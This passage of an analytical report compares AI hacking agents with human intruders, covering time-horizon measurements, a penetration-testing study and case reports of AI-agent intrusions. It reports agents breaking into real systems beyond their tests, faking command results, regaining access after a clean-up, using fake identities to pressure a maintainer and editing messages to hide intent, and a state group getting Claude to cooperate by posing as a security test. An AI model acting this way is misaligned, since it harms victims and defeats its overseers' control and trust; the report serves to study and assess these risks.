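None of these studies measured how often people recover from the same obstacles. Bouchari and colleagues solved all 30 challenges by hand, but they used their solutions to check the agents' progress, not as a record of human mistakes.

*AEGIS* (2026) compares agents' decisions with what a skilled tester would typically have done given the same information. One agent rejected a possible exploit because the software's version number didn't match, but a skilled tester would usually have tried it. The agents also explored too narrowly and reacted to problems that a tester would have prepared for. These comparisons rest on expert judgement about how good testers are supposed to behave. They may well be right, but real intruders may be less careful.

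Records of real intrusions contain some examples of people changing their approach. In CISA's 2024 case, the intruders tried several tools in turn to bring a file onto one server. Their aim and the machine stayed the same, so it is debatable whether this counts as a different approach under Lovelace and colleagues' rule. CISA's account also doesn't show what the intruders were thinking or what else they considered.

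Evidence of intruders returning after removal is harder to interpret. In CISA's case, the intruders broke into the second map server before anyone had removed them, so they were not returning. Intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor could keep their access through a standard clean-up, without having to break in again. Dwell time doesn't show whether intruders return, because it ends at detection, before defenders remove them.

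The records show how intruders prepare for failure more clearly than when they abandon one plan for another, because preparations leave files and settings that investigators can find later, while a decision to change plans may leave no trace. CISA's case, for example, includes an apparent backup channel. In the APT29 scenario that Irregular scored, which combines methods from several real campaigns, the attacker removes a noisy first foothold and installs two separate mechanisms for keeping access.

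The recovery rates of agents and human intruders can't yet be compared numerically. Calculating a recovery rate requires knowing how often an intruder met an obstacle and how often they got past it. Evaluators can count both for an agent because they have its complete log. Investigators usually see only part of what a person tried, and they are less likely to hear about intruders who gave up at the first obstacle, so the people in their records probably look more resourceful than intruders in general. The published cases show that human intruders switch tools and prepare backups, and the experiments show that agents can switch routes when a good alternative exists, but this evidence doesn't show which recovers more often.

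## Comparing agents with human attackers by time

Nobody has measured how often human intruders recover from a setback, but researchers have timed people at many kinds of hacking, so time seems a natural scale for comparing humans with AI agents. However, published figures in hours and days measure at least three different things, and confusing them leads to badly wrong conclusions.

### Work time, run time and dwell time

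AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours of work to complete its range The Last Ones. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder was present before someone noticed, was 14 days, or 336 hours. Because one figure measures work and the other measures time to detection, the ratio between them does not mean that an agent able to complete the range can manage only 6% of a typical intrusion.

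An expert working eight hours a day would finish the range's 20 hours of work in two and a half days. In a real network, a defender might spot the expert on the first afternoon, with most of the work undone. If nobody was watching, the expert could plant a backdoor, do nothing for a year and still have access. An intrusion involving the same 20 hours of work could therefore have a dwell time of three days or twelve months.

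Run time, the number of hours an agent actually runs, is a separate measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, on the same network with the same goal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, doesn't publish exact run times because they vary so much with the set-up and the company hosting the model.

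Work time is the most useful of the three for comparing difficulty, because it doesn't depend on how alert the defender is or how fast the server runs. The time horizon is also based on it.

### How a time horizon is estimated

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR first hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report typically about four human attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of a single slow attempt. For example, times of one, one and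 eight hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary mean of three hours and twenty minutes.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. The time horizon is the task length t at which p equals the chosen success rate.

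Suppose the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, which means β is about 0.69. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has even odds on two-hour tasks, 2 to 1 odds on one-hour tasks, and 4 to 1 odds, or an 80% chance, on half-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. For hacking tasks, AISI usually reports the 80% horizon, while Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, usually reports the 50% horizon, so their figures can't be compared directly.

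A 50% success rate across a set of tasks can also combine very different success rates on individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

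METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up. Solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In an intrusion, many agents can easily split the work of checking thousands of machines for a known flaw, but not the work of moving from one compromised machine to the next, because each discovery determines what to try next. The total human hours in a campaign may therefore overstate the time horizon an agent needs to carry it out.

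METR times people who are new to each task, as a contractor would be on the first day. Someone who knew the project would often be faster, so these times are a poor guide to ordinary office work. They are a better guide to intrusions, because an intruder also starts out unfamiliar with the network. The match weakens over a long campaign as the intruder learns how the organisation works.

### Doubling every four to six months

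In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its short hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to only about 45 minutes by April 2026. Instead, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview solved nearly all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

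The Lyptus study grew out of a smaller one. In June 2025, Peters applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks, as described in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). The best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, which was doubling roughly every five months. Peters writes in a grant report, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, that this work led to the formation of Lyptus, a non-profit based in Australia. For the larger study, Lyptus recruited ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

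Progress alone can't explain the rise from six minutes to three hours. Those two models came out in early 2026, about eight months after the first study. At either doubling time, six minutes would have grown to less than 20 minutes over that period. Most of the difference must come from changes in the tasks, the human times or the way the models were run. The two studies give similar estimates of the pace of progress, but different estimates of how long a task a model could handle.

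METR's results come mainly from software engineering tasks, with some from machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, revising an earlier estimate of 165 days. The estimate changed because METR used more tasks and new test software, which lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from about 2 hours and 17 minutes to roughly three and a half hours. METR published a further update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that this update puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

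| Source | Main type of task | Example of a time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 16 minutes at 80% success (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking tasks | About 3 hours at 50% success (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | About 3.5 hours at 50% success (GPT-5) | 4.3 months |
| METR, November 2026 | Software, with longer tasks added | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.6 months |

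A working week is longer than the 20 hours AISI estimates for The Last Ones, but the two figures shouldn't be combined to predict success on a network. METR's tasks are well specified, and a program can usually mark them. Agents do worse on messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR's researchers did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An intruder also has to make judgements that are hard to check, such as whether an administrator has become suspicious.

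Evaluators can also use time to measure how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers may therefore get a given level of hacking ability without a provider's safeguards about half a year after it first appears in a closed model.

### What token limits and estimated human times do

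AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimated time horizons, so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The longest task would take an expert only 12 hours. METR had a similar problem with its older tasks and warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

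Lyptus's results depend heavily on the token limit. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens, which rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time, the same increase would take about ten months of progress. But the extra tokens may not account for all of it, because rerunning only the failures also gives the model a second chance at tasks it might have solved the first time with better luck, while its lucky successes still count.

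The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for judging the newest models. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

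ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how such errors affect the results. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or unusually slow, by about as much as individuals normally differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of ten hours might really be about four hours or 23 hours. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

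Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But an error that grew with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by assigning stronger professionals to the harder tasks.

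Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They fitted a flexible curve to METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not analyse AISI's hacking tasks, where the pattern may differ.

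For comparisons with human intruders, these results are much better evidence of how quickly AI agents are improving than of how many hours a particular model's time horizon is. The length of hacking tasks that agents could complete was doubling at least every six months or so, but whether a model's horizon is three hours or ten depends heavily on how the evaluator tests it.

### Ten professionals and an agent on one network

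An evaluator can avoid estimating human times by giving people and agents the same network and the same number of hours. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines in regular use. They recruited ten security professionals, paid each $2,000, and asked for at least ten hours of work over four days of access. Each started with an ordinary student account.

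The agents included Codex, Claude Code and ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate component checks their findings. ARTEMIS also summarises its progress and clears its memory at intervals, which lets it work for much longer than the other scaffolds. It ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

The score for each vulnerability combined its technical complexity with its severity:

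total score = sum of (complexity + severity weight) over all vulnerabilities

The severity weight ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. The complexity score was based on ratings of how hard the flaw was to detect and to exploit. A tester who exploited the flaw earned the sum of the two ratings, while one who only confirmed that it existed earned the detection rating minus a fifth of the exploitation rating. A flaw rated 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation would be worth 9 complexity points if exploited and 3 if only confirmed.

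ARTEMIS came second out of 15 with a mixture of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents. With GPT-5 in every role, it came seventh.

| Place | Tester | Submissions | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
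| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with mixed models came second, and its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would still be second on severity alone, and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. But the researchers ran each version only once, and they acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The winner had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before the timed period began.

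Among the other agents, Claude Code refused the task and Codex finished in under 20 minutes. This helps explain why the scaffold made a large difference here, when more elaborate scaffolds had added little in CyberPersistBench. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and the simpler CyAgent 19.4, although the two did about equally well on a set of CTF challenges. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS improves planning over a long operation but adds no security knowledge, so it can help little with a short puzzle.

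The researchers measured the professionals' active time from their typing and found no correlation with results, partly because some people started a scan and came back later for the output. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once, so its ten hours included much more than ten hours of agent activity. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately sent a sub-agent to investigate each promising lead.

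Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled to use the interface, and it reported only minor faults in the tool before moving on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional got into, because the server's page wouldn't load in modern browsers and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

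When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It apparently had the technical skill to exploit them but had not recognised where to look.

ARTEMIS may also save less money than Lin and colleagues suggest. They compare $18 an hour for some versions with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional's salary. Hiring a tester costs an organisation more than the salary, so that version may still have been cheaper, but by much less than the $18 figure implies.

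A more basic limit for persistence is that the study's score rewards finding vulnerabilities and gives no separate credit for keeping access or spreading. The best professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to use one discovery to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. Ten hours is also short, since most professional tests take one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so neither ARTEMIS nor the professionals had to hide. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is probably out of date, but the professionals' results are still a useful baseline.

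### How long people take to break in

Researchers timed human attackers long before AI agents existed. *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on data from experiments in which students attacked a computer system, and proposes that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker knows too little to succeed often. In the standard phase, known methods work and breaches come fairly regularly. In the third phase, those methods have run out, so the attacker has to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again.

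In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same however long the attacker had already been trying. If breaches took ten hours of work on average, an attacker who had failed for twenty hours could still expect to need another ten. The chance of going ten hours without a breach would be about 37%, and the chance of going thirty would be about 5%.

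The students were not professional criminals, and they attacked a 1990s system, so the hours they took are weak evidence of how long intruders take today. The three phases may still apply. If attackers generally go through them, an average over a whole operation would be misleading, because an attacker would slow down sharply after using up the known methods.

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) analysed detected intrusions on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. An exponential distribution fitted the data poorly. A log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions significantly better, as did a Pareto distribution for the time to the first intrusion. Both allow for many short times and a few extremely long ones. The time to compromise tended to fall with each successive intrusion on the same computer.

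The two studies may not conflict, because differences between computers could produce Holm's pattern even if each computer faced a constant risk. Suppose half the computers in a company suffer an intrusion once a month on average and the other half once every 20 months. After six months, nearly all the computers with no intrusion are from the safer half, so first intrusions become rarer. Most of the computers with a third or fourth intrusion are from the weaker half, so the later intervals in the pooled data look shorter.

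Holm's times also can't serve as human work times for a time horizon, because they measure calendar time between detected intrusions, not effort. A computer may go a year without a detected intrusion because it is hard to break into, because nobody tried, or because nobody noticed. The students' times come closer to work times, but both studies are about breaking in, and neither gives a human time for keeping access or for spreading through a network.

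## Reports of real intrusions carried out by AI agents

Since September 2025, AI agents have broken into organisations that had not agreed to be tested. Spies or criminals used some of these agents, while others were being evaluated and reached real systems outside the evaluation. The published accounts are case reports. The victims had real users and defenders, but nobody controlled the conditions or counted the failed attempts.

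### Spies who approved each stage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions but gives no exact number.

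Human operators chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as a security firm's test of defences. Claude then mapped the networks, found and exploited flaws, collected login details, worked out which systems those logins opened, and sorted the stolen data. In one operation it also created a hidden account for getting back in. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen logins for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

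Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It doesn't define a unit of work, so the share could refer to commands, hours or something else. If it refers to commands, a person who made every important decision could still account for only a small share. The figure is good evidence that the group saved a lot of labour, but not that Claude could have run the campaign alone. Claude also reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

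The group's system recorded stolen logins, discovered services and its progress, which let it resume work over several days. Agents in penetration tests often lose track of this information.

Anthropic published no dwell time for any victim. It thinks the group handed lasting access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted, but Anthropic can see only what happens through Claude. Banning the accounts ended the group's use of Claude but may not have ended its access to its victims.

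### Ransomware with no saved key

The security company Sysdig reported an extortion attack from late June 2026 by an intruder it calls JadePuffer. According to CyberScoop, the operation included reconnaissance, stealing logins, lateral movement, keeping access, encrypting data and delivering the ransom note. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) describes the attack as having no human at the keyboard, but CyberScoop notes that the agent did not carry out every step.

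The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items but never saved the decryption key, so nobody could recover them. This is a serious mistake for an extortionist, because victims have little reason to pay for data they can't get back.

Sysdig's Michael Clark told ITPro that the agent retried failed steps with adjusted settings and once went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. The head of Salt Security, another security company, said human attackers would instead stop, consult and try again later. One sequence is not enough to estimate a recovery rate, and changing only the settings would not count as a different approach under Lovelace and colleagues' rule.

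Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other campaigns, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. The organisations targeted in the espionage campaign were not necessarily breached, and most targets in the 2025 campaign were not confirmed as victims.

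### 700 agents against Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The victim, the developer of the agents and an outside evaluator have all published accounts of it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an intruder that broke in with a malicious dataset, gained control of individual machines, collected login details and moved into several internal server clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the system used.

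The agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company realized this on July 20, after an alert about its own systems, and announced it the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

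OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, each with instructions to exploit one specified flaw, and some of the tasks were impossible. No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, they attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They organised themselves, and some took on the job of assigning work to others.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack did not help them in the evaluation, because most already had the answer OpenAI's scorer required and the scorer did not run the extra check they were trying to defeat.

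The length of the intrusion depends on which event is counted as its start. In a later timeline, Hugging Face says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The actions it recovered span about four and a half days, from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. OpenAI dates the first successful command on a Hugging Face server to the evening of July 11, less than two days before the intrusion ended. OpenAI's summary gives only a date, July 12, for the spread across several clusters, which is too imprecise to compare with CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes.

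The agents may have been able to stay longer than they did. METR found that a large share of the agents' evaluation runs stopped at about the same time early on July 12, for reasons it doesn't know, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. The end of the runs therefore removed some agents that defenders would normally have had to remove themselves.

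### Getting back in after a clean-up

Agents had been exploiting OpenAI's internal systems for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. They gained administrator access to an internal software store on June 26. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the store. By July 8 agents had regained internet access and a message board, and on July 13 they forged new administrator credentials. By July 19 they controlled a research cluster, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets.

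This is a rare documented case of AI agents regaining access after defenders had removed it. The agents did not need a foothold to survive the rebuild, which had wiped the message board. Those that created the new board came from evaluation runs that OpenAI started afterwards, so in CyberPersistBench's terms they broke in again rather than kept their access.

Access did survive in another part of the incident. On July 19, an internal model in a separate run found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. An agent can leave behind access that another agent uses after the first has stopped running, much as one criminal group hands access to another.

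Dwell time is unclear here, as it was at Hugging Face. An alert on June 27 led OpenAI's staff to the message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. The full investigation began on July 19. Measured from the administrator access on June 26, the dwell time is one day if the June 27 alert counts as detection and 23 days if it doesn't.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during CTF exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access. The incidents involved seven runs, in each of which a single agent worked without guidance for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

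- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real.
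- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found that it could not abort its task.

The Mythos 5 case includes a good example of adaptation. The agent needed an email address to publish the package, and it tried to pay for a phone number to get one. When it couldn't find the money, it looked for another provider and found a free one that the package repository had not blocked. The 15 installations are weaker evidence of lateral movement, because those systems may not have been connected to each other and the agent is known to have exploited only one.

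Anthropic restarted the internal research model from various points in the record, and in most of the new runs it carried on attacking. The original run alone would therefore be misleading, because it makes the model look much more likely to stop than it was.

Anthropic found these cases by searching its logs. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but the company identified it only in August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful rate of intrusion, because most of those agents had no opportunity to attack anyone. Controlled tests have the same problem of exposure.

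### Ten of AISI's 122 runs

AISI's case looks more like an experiment because the number of runs is known. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

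In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting over under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though some of the 19 actions had limited effects outside the test.

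AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The agents had permission to use the internet, and none tried to break into AISI's other systems. No person directed the unsanctioned actions. Most were attempted rather than successful intrusions, so they are better evidence of sustained effort than of an ability to keep access or spread.

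Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because AISI had switched off the misuse filters and, in a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used public messages and reusable accounts that one agent had left. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

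### Five clocks and no typical dwell time

The published times measure different things, as the table shows.

| Case | Published time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 1–4 hours | Claude's work in one example, from scanning a target to exploring inside it |
| JadePuffer, June 2026 | 31 seconds | One failed login to a working fix |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 2.5 days | Time inside the victim's systems |
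| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | 10–34 hours | Active work in each run |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | July 25–28 | Dates of the unsanctioned actions |

Only the Hugging Face figure resembles a dwell time. It is much shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median for 2025, but this doesn't show that the agents are worse than people at staying hidden. Hundreds of agents working at once produce far more detectable activity than one careful spy, and these agents were seeking information about a scorer rather than months of access. A single intrusion is also not enough to predict how long the next one would go undetected.

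One well-documented case is enough to show that AI agents can carry out an intrusion outside a test. The agents at Hugging Face found previously unknown flaws in a working company's systems and spread through several clusters. Before July 2026, someone could reasonably have argued that agents succeed on ranges only because the designers leave a route open for them. Even many reports of real intrusions would not show how often they happen without a count of the attempts.

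### Relying on the developers' logs

A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can record nearly every command, including failed ones. That is why the account of how Mythos 5 got its email address is so detailed, while CISA could not determine how the intruders in its 2024 case gained higher privileges.

The same dependence limits which cases become public. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model from more than 17,000 recorded events, and it became known only because OpenAI checked its own systems. If an intruder runs an open model on private machines, no developer has logs to check. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent models that a few companies host and monitor.

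Logs can also be wrong or incomplete. The OpenAI agents developed ways to make a command appear to return a false result, and METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but METR acknowledges that subtler ones would have been harder to notice. METR believes its transcripts captured a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

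METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with METR and could remove confidential material, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems was outside the agreed scope, so the account of that part relies on what OpenAI said. Three researchers spent six days on site with more than a thousand very long transcripts, and had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of the material. They found errors in its work and expect they missed others.

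An agent's actions can be explained in different ways even when the logs are complete. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. Both accounts described the same actions. The commands and their results are much firmer evidence for comparisons with human intruders than any explanation of why the agent chose them.

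METR has said that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR has since agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. AISI also plans to have METR review its case.

### Mandiant's judgement on 2025

Mandiant says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures, and it does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Its investigators did see attackers use AI, mostly to save effort in reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. They also saw a password-stealing program that used an AI tool already on the victim's machine to look for more login details.

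The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed is consistent with this judgement. Mandiant's published percentages imply that it investigated about 412 intrusions in 2025. If "a handful" means five, the campaign's confirmed intrusions would be only about 1% of that total, even if Mandiant had investigated all five.

The two companies also answer different questions. If an agent enters through an unpatched server, the intrusion is AI-driven, but a response firm could reasonably attribute the breach to the missing patch. Agents could therefore take over most of intruders' work while "human and systemic failures" remained the leading cause of breaches.

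Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team reaches a similar view of roughly the same period in its *Incident Response Report* (2026), which says that attackers are still early in adopting AI and that most breaches follow familiar paths. Both companies' cases predate the incidents of 2026.

Organisations have expressed more alarm in later assessments, but mainly when discussing their own cases. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. According to CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's September report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. That conclusion is about Claude users whom Anthropic caught, and it concerns what they could do rather than how many organisations they breached.

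AISI was more cautious in August, when it said it saw no clear indication of similar unsanctioned activity outside testing. That statement is about agents acting without orders, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that spies and criminals were directing agents at real victims. None of these assessments estimates what share of all intrusions AI agents carry out. An estimate would require a set of intrusions that investigators selected without regard to AI, and a reliable way to tell whether a person or an agent issued the commands in each one.
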